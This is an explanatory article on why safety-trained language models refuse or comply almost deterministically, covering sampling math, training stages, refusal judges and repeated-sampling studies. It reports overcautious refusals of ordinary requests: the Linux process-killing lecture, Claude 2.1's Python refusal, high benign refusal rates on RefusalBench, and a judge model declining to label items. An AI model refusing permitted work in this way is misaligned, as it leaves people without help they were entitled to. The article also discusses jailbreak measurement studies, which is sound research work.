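# Why safety-trained language models refuse or comply almost deterministically

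## How a language model comes to refuse

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying language models to refuse some requests and answer the rest. Most requests clearly belong to one group or the other. Near the border, a safety-trained model often gives nearly the same verdict each time a request is repeated, but the opposite verdict after a small rewording, which is harder to explain. In an invented example, someone asks "How do I get a padlock open without the key?" in a hundred separate conversations, and the model refuses ninety-eight times. The person then asks "I've lost the key to my garden shed, how do I get the padlock open?" in another hundred, and the model gives instructions ninety-nine times.

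A safety-trained language model tends to refuse a given request almost every time or answer it almost every time. This is odd because the model draws each word at random from a set of candidates, so two replies to one question rarely match word for word. A borderline request might therefore be expected to get mixed results, say sixty refusals and forty answers. To explain the consistency, we need to start with how the model samples words and how training changes the odds. The explanation also has consequences for anyone trying to predict refusals, get past them or make them less frequent on harmless questions.

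### From scores to probabilities

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a logit can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the reply.

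Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With just two options, scored a and b, the formula shrinks to a single curve. The probability of the first option is

p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = a − b.

This is the logistic curve, and z is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The same conversion applies to whole replies. Here p is the compliance probability, the chance that a model does what a fixed prompt asks under fixed sampling settings, and we assume for now that every other reply is a refusal. The model is then more likely to comply than refuse when the log-odds are positive, less likely when they are negative, and equally likely to do either when they are zero.

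| Log-odds of complying | Compliance probability | Refusals to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | about 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | about 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 1 in 22,000 |

For negative log-odds, the probabilities of complying and refusing swap. Equal steps in log-odds change the compliance probability by very different amounts. Going from 0 to 2 raises it by 38 percentage points, while going from 5 to 7 raises it by about half a point. A model at 5 or above therefore looks deterministic to anyone who samples it a few dozen times, although every word is still drawn at random. In the padlock example, the log-odds are about −3.9 for the first wording and about +4.6 for the second, so the extra words raised them by roughly 8.5. The puzzle is why a borderline request has log-odds so far from zero, and why a few extra words are enough to move them so far to the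 other side.

A refusal is a sequence of tokens that can open with an apology, a warning or a flat no. The probability of each possible reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The probability of compliance is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that give what was asked, which can conveniently be expressed as log-odds. The network doesn't output this sum, so researchers have to estimate it from samples or from a proxy measured inside the network.

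Before softmax, the program can divide every score by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four words, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 puts all four words between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt always yields the same text.

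For a choice between two tokens, a log-odds of 2 gives the likelier token a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. Whole replies do not follow this formula exactly, because temperature is applied separately at each token. Some apparent decisiveness is therefore due to a low temperature. Under greedy decoding, a model that assigns 51% to one opening word and 49% to another will choose the first every time, so a hundred identical refusals give no more information than one. Repeated sampling is informative only at a temperature well above zero, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

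### How training puts refusals there

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In their example, from early work with GPT, the model received an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. A base model can produce a refusal when that is a likely continuation, but nobody has yet trained it on which requests to decline.

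The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning. The developers assemble a large set of instructions, each with a good reply, and train the model to predict the reply token by token. Some of the replies are refusals. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the instruction asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the reply apologises, explains that this is illegal without consent, and declines.

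*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making only around 5% of the training set safety examples is often enough for a model to reply safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. The model cannot have seen most of those prompts in training, so it must have learned something general. This helps it refuse new harmful requests, but it might also lead it to refuse requests that merely resemble harmful ones.

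In the third stage, preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies instead of single ones. For each prompt, a person or another model has marked one reply as chosen and the other as rejected. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, a parent going out to the cinema wants the chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The chosen reply declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one cheerfully asks for the daughter's name. Training makes replies like the first more probable and replies like the second less so, so the model now learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning adjusts the model one token at a time, while preference training compares whole responses.

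The classic version of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes. First, people evaluate the model's outputs. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate those evaluations by giving any reply a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce replies with high scores.

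If training optimizes too strongly for reward, the model drifts towards text that the reward model overrates and people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had at the start of this stage. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure the difference, and its weight is usually written β. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to increase reward. A later section covers how this tradeoff acts on a small difference in reward between refusing and complying.

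Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, pursues the same goal by training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO once, with β set to 0.1, over more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. For the safety pairs, the developers compared a curated collection of refusals written by people with refusals that they induced from the model itself through the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. They chose the model's own refusals.

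A fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. It matters here mainly because it produces reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Leading developers now run many rounds of these stages, and Lambert notes that they have not published the full details. He also points out that modern chat products surround the main model with separate safety filters that can intercept a prompt or a reply. A chatbot's refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model, so experiments are easier to interpret when they use a model with downloadable weights, run without such filters.

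This training can fail in two ways. One is overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. Lambert gives an example from 2023, when a user asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, and received a lecture on the ethics of harming "Linux processes or any other living being". Later that year, Claude 2.1 gave a shorter refusal to a similar question about Python. Lambert attributes such refusals to the weight the models gave to single words like "kill". He is reluctant to blame RLHF itself, because the developers' guidelines for training data set the balance between caution and usefulness, and deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed. He says these refusals have since become less prominent. The other failure is complying with a request the model was trained to refuse, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak.

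### What counts as a refusal

Every refusal rate depends on a judge, the person or program that sorts the model's replies. The usual categories are refusal, compliance and, in some studies, partial answer. Most judges are now language models that follow written criteria.

Checking replies for harmful content does not show whether a model refused. In an example from *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the question is "How to kill a Python process?", and both a refusal and a correct answer are harmless. Rao, Han and colleagues tested how well several detectors spot refusals, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A list of stock refusal phrases scored 71.0, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt scored 98.1, and their own purpose-built classifier, WildGuard, scored 92.8. Three people labelling refusals for the same project also disagreed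 on some replies, reaching a Fleiss kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Phrase lists did worse still in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which compared a phrase list and a safety classifier with human labels on 50 replies to harmful instructions. The list never labeled a compliant reply as a refusal, but it caught only 36% of the real refusals because models refuse in more ways than any list covers. The classifier labeled 86% of all replies correctly. Results based only on phrase matching warrant some suspicion, since they can make a model look far more compliant than it is.

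Better judges still have to follow a rubric, and the rubrics conflict. For example, a reply might say that the assistant cannot help and then give the instructions anyway. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts this as a refusal because its label depends only on whether the reply contains a refusing sentence. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance because the harmful material was produced, and the same reasoning would apply to this reply. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a third label, partial refusal, for replies that comply but add a disclaimer or elements of refusal.

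Studies classify partial answers differently. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts them as compliance, whereas *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them with refusals when it checks its judges. Two studies can therefore report different refusal rates from identical replies. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the researcher is studying. A researcher worried about dangerous information leaking out will care whether the content appeared, while one studying what triggers a refusal will care about the sentence in which the model refuses.

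Borderline prompts tend to produce the replies that are hardest to classify. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked WildGuard against three human annotators on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts for measuring exaggerated caution. The classifier matched the human majority on 89.5% of the replies. The annotators were divided on replies that asked for clarification, or that admitted a limitation and then helped a little, while WildGuard labelled them refusals. The two judges in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* also erred mostly towards refusal. On a sample chosen to be difficult, they agreed with each other on 89 replies and matched a human on 81 of those. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply as declined and the human read it as compliant. The model that labelled replies for *SomaliBench Eval* declined to label 34 of the 800 items because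 of its safety training, so a person labelled those by hand.

Such errors are especially damaging to a study of decisiveness. Suppose a model refuses a prompt every time, and the judge mislabels one reply in ten at random. The measured compliance probability is then 0.1, a log-odds of about −2.2, whether the true log-odds are −5 or −10. Random labelling errors therefore make a decisive model look less decisive. Errors shared across the replies to one prompt can make a model look more decisive than it is. *Which Words a Model Fears* uses a judge that reads all ten replies to a prompt in one pass, and acknowledges that this can correlate the judge's mistakes. If all ten replies get the same wrong label, they look unanimous. Coarse labels can also exaggerate agreement. If partial answers count as compliance, a prompt that gets a full answer half the time and a partial answer the other half will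 look like one the model always answers the same way.

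## Three things that "sharp" can mean

Even with a perfect judge, calling a model's refusals "sharp" can mean three different things. The model may repeatedly make the same decision on one prompt, it may be inconsistent on only a few prompts in a collection, or its decision may change abruptly when the prompt changes slightly. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

Consistency is a property of a single prompt. If the model complies with probability p, the more common verdict has probability max(p, 1 − p), and two samples agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Both measures are 0.5 when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and 1 when it always gives the same verdict. For the padlock question, which the model refused in 98 of 100 conversations, they are 0.98 and 0.96.

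Bimodality is a property of a set of prompts. To check for it, a researcher estimates p for every prompt in the set and plots a histogram of the estimates. The set is bimodal if the estimates cluster near 0 and near 1, with few in between.

Steepness is how fast p changes along a path. A researcher creates the path by changing a prompt step by step, or by turning some variable inside the model up or down.

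A model that refused everything would be perfectly consistent, but its histogram would have only one pile and it would have no steep boundary. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, found something close to this. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Given that average, refusal must have been more likely than not for at least 83% of the benign prompts. The model therefore leaned firmly toward refusal on most of them, but it refused the two groups at nearly the same rate.

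Steepness can also occur without consistency. If one added word moves the compliance probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the change is abrupt, but the model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses on both versions. Bimodality is more closely tied to consistency, since prompts with compliance probabilities near 0 or 1 get consistent verdicts. But bimodality does not require a steep boundary, as a little mathematics shows.

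### A simple model of the boundary

Suppose we could rate every request from 0 to 10 by how harmless it looks, and call the rating x. The simplest curve that takes a model from refusing to complying is the logistic curve again:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀))).

The log-odds of complying are k(x − x₀), which is linear in the rating x. The constant x₀ is the rating at which the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and k is the steepness, the log-odds gained per point of x. The probability of complying, p, has slope kp(1 − p), which is largest at x₀, where it equals k/4. It rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/k points. With k = 1 that rise takes up nearly half of the ten-point scale, and with k = 10 it takes less than half a point.

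The value of k depends on the units of x. If we rated the same requests from 0 to 100, k would be ten times smaller for the same model. A boundary is therefore steep only relative to something else, such as how far an ordinary paraphrase moves x. For a choice between two tokens, halving the temperature also doubles k, because it doubles the log-odds. The same curve can describe how refusal changes with an internal variable such as steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusal rises steeply with some steering directions and more gradually with others.

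A prompt at x₀ is sometimes refused and sometimes answered, however large k is. A steep boundary narrows the range of x where this happens, but someone searching for prompts in that range may still find many. The formula also assumes that the probability approaches 0% at one end of the scale and 100% at the other. A real model might level off at 5% or 90%, in which case the curve would need a floor or a ceiling.

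### When the histogram has two peaks

Suppose that across a set of prompts the log-odds z follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance s². Most prompts then have log-odds near zero, and it seems that most compliance probabilities should be near 0.5. But the density of p is

f(p) = exp(−z²/2s²) / (s√(2π) · p(1 − p)), where z = log(p/(1 − p)).

The exponential is the bell curve, and it shrinks as z moves away from zero. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) grows as p approaches 0 or 1. A band one percentage point wide covers 0.04 units of log-odds near p = 0.5 and 0.21 units near p = 0.95. The outer bands therefore include prompts from a wider stretch of the bell curve, which can make up for the curve being lower there.

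A little way from the middle, the bell curve lowers log f by z²/(2s²) and the division raises it by about z²/4. The increase is larger than the decrease when s² is greater than 2, and f then has a valley at p = 0.5 between two peaks.

The exact condition for two peaks comes from setting the derivative of log f with respect to z to zero, which gives z = s² tanh(z/2). The right-hand side passes through zero with slope s²/2 and flattens out on both sides. If s² is 2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, and the histogram has one peak. If s² is more than 2, there is also one positive and one negative solution, and these are the two peaks.

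| Standard deviation s | Variance s² | Peaks of the distribution of p | Prompts with p between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | one, at 0.5 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 73% |
| 5 | 25 | almost exactly 0 and 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 100 | almost exactly 0 and 1 | 17% |

Two peaks are weak evidence of decisiveness. At s = 1.5 the histogram already has two peaks, but they are far from 0 and 1, and most prompts have a refusal probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Even at s = 10, about one prompt in six is in that range. The share of prompts in a fixed range such as this is therefore more informative than the number of peaks. If the mean of the log-odds is not zero, two peaks require a larger variance, and one is bigger than the other.

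The same arithmetic applies when ecologists estimate the chance that a species occupies a site. They often assumed a very wide normal distribution for the log-odds, intending to express ignorance. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* warns that this choice becomes informative when converted to probabilities, and *Inferring species richness using multispecies occupancy modeling* notes that the resulting distribution is U-shaped and can bias estimates towards 0 and 1. Over half of the relevant studies in the second paper's literature review used a standard deviation of 31 or more. At 31, fewer than 6% of the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

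### How the choice of prompts shapes the histogram

If x₀ is the average rating in the set, then s is k times the standard deviation of x. A wide spread of log-odds can therefore come from a steep boundary or from a varied set of prompts, and we can't tell which from the histogram alone.

With a gentle boundary (k = 1, x₀ = 5), a benchmark made only of plainly harmful requests, rated 0 to 1, and plainly harmless ones, rated 9 to 10, gives compliance probabilities that are all below 0.02 or above 0.98. The histogram has a peak at each end and nothing in the middle, although the same model would comply with requests rated 4, 5 and 6 about 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. With a steep boundary (k = 10) and prompts whose ratings are centered on the border with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, s is 1 and the histogram has a single peak at 0.5.

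Some studies deliberately exclude prompts that draw mixed or intermediate responses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) started with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and sampled 25 outputs for each. To compare clear refusals with clear compliance inside the model, it kept only prompts for which at least 80% of the outputs scored near the same end of the scale. This filter is sensible for that purpose, but a histogram of the remaining prompts would be bimodal whatever the model was like.

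A graded set is better for studying the boundary. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm, with twice as many at the middle level as at any other. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task fixed and varies the apparent intent from benign through dual-use to malicious. Researchers can therefore follow one task across the boundary, and a change in the verdict is less likely to reflect a change of subject.

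### The Beta distribution and what few samples hide

The normal model is convenient for deriving a threshold, but for fitting data, statisticians often use the Beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If both parameters are above 1, the density has a single hump, and if both equal 1, it is flat. If both are below 1, it rises steeply at both ends to form a U, the shape people mean when they say a model is decisive on nearly everything. If only one is below 1, the prompts pile up at one end.

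In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted Beta distributions to the success rates of jailbreaks. They tested twelve set-ups, combining three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, and sampled each of 159 harmful requests 10,000 times. Only two set-ups, both using the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini, gave a U-shaped distribution, with requests clustered towards both zero and one. In eight set-ups the requests clustered only towards zero, and in the other two only towards one. Nine of the twelve fits passed a statistical check. Feng and colleagues attributed the poor fits to borderline test results or to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

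These fits provide evidence about bimodality across requests, but little about consistency. The attacks can produce a new wording at every attempt, so at a success rate of 0.5 the model might comply with each wording about half the time, or it might always comply with half of the wordings and always refuse the others. Feng and colleagues also stress that the parameters are specific to the set of requests and the combination of attack, model and judge.

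They had thousands of samples per request, but many studies have five or ten, or only one. With one sample, every prompt's measured compliance rate is exactly 0 or 1, so the histogram has no middle. With five, a prompt whose compliance probability is 0.1 yields no compliant replies 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant reply from that prompt. If compliance probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of the prompts would still give the same result in all five samples.

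Unanimity in a small sample therefore rules out very little. After five refusals in five tries, a compliance probability as high as 45% is still consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. After a hundred refusals in a hundred tries, the upper limit falls to about 3%, or log-odds of −3.5. Lowering it to log-odds of −10 would take about 66,000 refusals in a row.

The distribution of p across a whole set of prompts is easier to estimate than the consistency of one prompt, provided the analysis allows for sampling noise. Feng and colleagues do this by fitting the counts themselves, using the probability that a Beta-distributed p would produce them, rather than fitting a curve to each prompt's observed frequency as if it were exact. In simulations with 159 requests, ten samples per request did much better than five, and fifty did almost as well as a thousand. When they fixed the total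 at 10,000 samples, the most precise estimate of a came from about ten samples on each of 1,000 requests. Using more prompts is therefore the better way to measure whether a model is decisive in general, though measuring the consistency of a single prompt still requires sampling it many times.

### How judges create or erase a middle

Partial answers make "the middle" ambiguous. A model that always gives half the requested help is consistent, unlike one that alternates between full help and refusal. If a judge scores replies 0, 0.5 or 1, as in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), both models average 0.5, and only the individual scores distinguish them.

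Developers now train models to give such replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as possible within safety limits, including by giving partial answers that leave out actionable detail. After such training, a histogram of how much help a model gives should show more replies in the middle, even if the model makes the same choice every time for a given prompt. In *RefusalBench*, 15.8% of replies partially complied. The refusal rate was 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% when partial and non-responsive replies were also counted.

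The choice of judge can also change how many replies are classed as falling between refusal and compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same replies using the same rubric, which had classes for refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. For 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to jailbreak prompts, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the judge. Of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B, Claude Opus 5 labelled 114 as evasive, while the much smaller gemma-2-9b-it labelled 334 as evasive.

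Many of the attacks asked for the harmful content as fiction or history, and the rubric listed fiction and educational overviews among the signs of evasion. The smaller judges seem to have classified replies by their style and missed the instructions inside them. One of these judges, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled none of the Gemma replies as compliant, yet its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. High overall agreement can therefore hide a judge's failures on replies that are harder to classify than those at the ends of the scale.

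Conversely, a histogram of harm scores can look bimodal partly because of how the judge uses its scale. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. One judge scored harm from 0 to 10, but its scores clustered at 0 and 10, so the success rate only ranged from 5.6% to 6.2% as the cutoff moved. Another judge scored from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Across all eight evaluators, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators were unanimous on 928 replies, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as successful attacks. So the choice of judge matters most for the replies that would fall in the middle of the histogram.

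### Sudden changes along a scale and during training

The variable x could be a property of the prompt, the sampling temperature, or the number of training steps, and a sudden change means something different in each case.

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adapted a general method from physics for finding such changes. They choose evenly spaced values of one variable and sample text from the model at each. At each midpoint between neighboring values, they pool the outputs from a few values on each side and measure how much the two pools differ. Their main measure is 0 if the pools are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell which side a text came from. A peak in this measure marks a possible transition. The method requires no judge, but it also detects changes in the text that don't affect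 the verdict.

In their simplest test, they asked models whether a number was larger than 42, and varied the number. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a clear peak at 42, while the base models had none. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia research models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. An abrupt change in output can therefore come from how the tokenizer splits the text rather than from a change in meaning.

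The method also works for refusals if we compare verdicts rather than texts. Total variation, one of the distances that Arnold and colleagues use, is then the difference in compliance probability between the two sides. On a logistic curve this difference peaks at x₀ for every value of k, so the peak's position shows where the boundary is, while its height and width show whether the boundary is steep.

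Researchers varied the temperature of a small Pythia model and found peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5, separating repetitive, sensible and random text. They call the change at 0.5 a crossover rather than a phase transition in the strict physical sense, and found one even in a simple program that picks words by overall frequency. Such changes come from the sampling procedure and are not evidence of a boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

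Sharpness during training is how quickly the response to a fixed prompt changes as the model is trained. It is separate from steepness, since a model could acquire a steep boundary gradually or a gentle one quickly. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family, on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, while the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and every later one refused nearly all. The change therefore happened during fine-tuning, but comparing finished stages can't show whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. The comparison also can't show how steep the boundary is, because all the prompts were harmful.

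The verdict can change abruptly during training even if the network changes gradually. If the log-odds of compliance rise steadily from −20 to 20, the probability of compliance goes from 10% to 90% in only 11% of the training time. Under greedy decoding, a choice between two tokens would flip in a single step. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studied a related case, in which models were trained to prefer one word over a near-synonym. The measured preference jumped suddenly, which looked like a reorganisation of the model's word representations. But the jumps persisted when the researchers froze those representations, so they attributed the jumps to the softmax step. Their test covered only ten sentences, none of them about refusal.

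Research on emergent abilities uses "bimodal" in another sense. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, changing only the random seed, and found that at many sizes they split into two groups, one that handled longer sums well and one that did not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some abilities also appear abruptly and at unpredictable points within a training run. The two groups in the first study consist of separately trained models, so they don't show how any one model would divide a set of prompts.

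## How consistent models are when asked again

Researchers can measure consistency directly by sending a model the same prompt many times and checking whether it refuses or complies each time. Most safety benchmarks use each prompt only once or a few times. Studies with more repeats find that models always refuse or always comply on most prompts, and sometimes refuse and sometimes comply on a minority. The measured size of that minority depends on the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of repeats and the judge that labels the responses.

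### Twenty replies to each harmful prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Larsen scored each prompt by the share of its 20 replies that had the most common label, and called the prompt unstable if that share was below 0.8 (fewer than 16 replies).

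For Llama 3.1 8B, the median prompt scored 1. The label never changed on 68% of the prompts, changed occasionally on 17.7%, and was unstable on the remaining 14.3%.

This is far more agreement than we would expect if every prompt had the same chance of refusal. Llama refused 83.1% of the time overall, so with that chance for every prompt, it would have refused only about 2.5% of prompts all 20 times (0.831²⁰ ≈ 0.025). The chance of refusal must therefore differ greatly from prompt to prompt and be close to 0 or 1 for most of them.

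Nearly all of those prompts were at the refusal end. Larsen describes two groups, a large one that the model consistently refused and a smaller one with lower scores and varying rates of compliance. There was no third group that the model reliably answered, which is unsurprising for a set of harmful requests. Only 5.9% of Llama's replies complied, so Llama can have complied at least half the time on at most 11.8% of the prompts. The study is good evidence of consistency, but it can't show whether a broader set of prompts would form two peaks.

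The design can also exaggerate inconsistency. It counts a switch between refusal and a partial answer as a change of verdict, even if the model never gives full help. It also mixes four temperatures across the 20 replies, so a prompt that always gets one verdict at a low temperature and another at a high one would still count as inconsistent. Half of the replies, though, came at temperatures of 0 or 0.3, which make a model look more consistent than it is at 1.

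Larsen found less agreement at higher temperatures. The mean score fell from 0.951 at a temperature of 0 to 0.896 at 1, while the share of wavering prompts rose from 9.5% to 19.6%. Larsen calls these shares both flip rates and instability rates. "Instability rate" fits the mean scores better, and it excludes prompts on which only one reply in five differed. Higher temperatures did not increase compliance, which was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, probably because the replies became less coherent.

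A model's verdict can change even at a temperature of 0, where greedy decoding always picks the top-scoring token. Graphics processors round their results, and the rounding errors can vary with the order of the calculations. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. Larsen names such rounding as a possible cause of the changes.

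To compare the four models, Larsen had a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label every reply.

| Model | Replies that refused | Mean score | Prompts scoring below 0.8 | Prompts with any change of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 6.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 10.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 11.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 12.0% | 26.3% |

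The new judge lowered Llama's unstable share from 14.3% to 10.4%. That drop of 3.9 percentage points is large compared with the 5.3-point gap between the most and least consistent models. The results also depend on the cutoff, with Qwen2.5's unstable share rising from 8.2% at a cutoff of 0.7 to 18.9% at 0.9. Larsen suggests a possible tradeoff between stability and caution, because Gemma was both the most consistent model and the least likely to refuse. Four models are too few to establish that, and Qwen2.5 was the least consistent but refused only slightly more often than Gemma.

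The least stable prompts, those scoring below 0.5, were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics or book passages. One such request drew two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven compliant replies. The labels may have varied so much because quoting a few lines of a song falls between refusing and complying. Prompts containing words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others (a correlation of 0.18 with the score), and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). A classifier using such surface features separated stable from unstable prompts with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

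Larsen also estimated how many replies an evaluator needs by drawing random samples from each prompt's 20 labels. A single reply matched the majority label of the full set 92.4% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95.0% of the time. The match rate rose to 96.3% with five replies, 97.8% with ten and 99.4% with twenty. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, which is usually enough to find the most common label but not a rare one.

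### Asking again after a refusal

Larsen tested small models on harmful requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* covers large commercial models refusing mostly harmless ones. It first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks once to each of six models. When a model refused a prompt from outside the benchmarks' harmful sets, the study sent it that prompt four more times in new conversations. Two judges from other companies labelled each reply, and a reply counted only if they agreed. A prompt with at least three agreed labels counted as mixed if at least one reply was labelled a refusal and at least one was not.

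| Model | Retested prompts with enough agreed labels | Prompts with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |

Across all six models, about 10% of the retested prompts got mixed verdicts. If compliance probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 60% of the prompts that a model refused once would get mixed verdicts in four more tries. Several of the benchmarks collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a person might call many of these prompts borderline, but the models evidently responded to most of them consistently.

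The retest misses some inconsistency. If a model refused a prompt at first and then answered it all four times in the retest, the prompt does not count as mixed, even though the model's response changed. The retest also excluded prompts that the model answered the first time, so it does not measure how often the model would refuse them if asked again. Four replies are also too few to catch most rare exceptions.

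The model seems to have leaned towards refusing even the mixed prompts. When the study later drew one new reply to each, 23.1% complied, compared with 42.3% in the retest. This suggests that many of the compliant replies in the retest were unusual answers to prompts the model normally refuses.

GPT-5.6 sol's very low figure may partly reflect its sampling settings, which the study left at each provider's defaults. In the main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 sol replies produced under identical conditions matched byte for byte, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and below 0.7% for every model from Anthropic and Google. This much repetition suggests nearly greedy sampling, which would make the model answer consistently even on prompts where its underlying probabilities of refusing and complying are fairly even.

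### Why judges disagree near the boundary

The percentages in the table also depend on how replies are counted when the judges disagree. About 13% of the retested prompts were dropped because the judges agreed on the labels of fewer than three replies. Under the most permissive rule, which counts every reply as a non-refusal unless both judges call it a refusal, the mixed share rises to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6 sol alone, the mixed share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% across defensible rules. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* therefore treats its figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and warns against using them to rank models.

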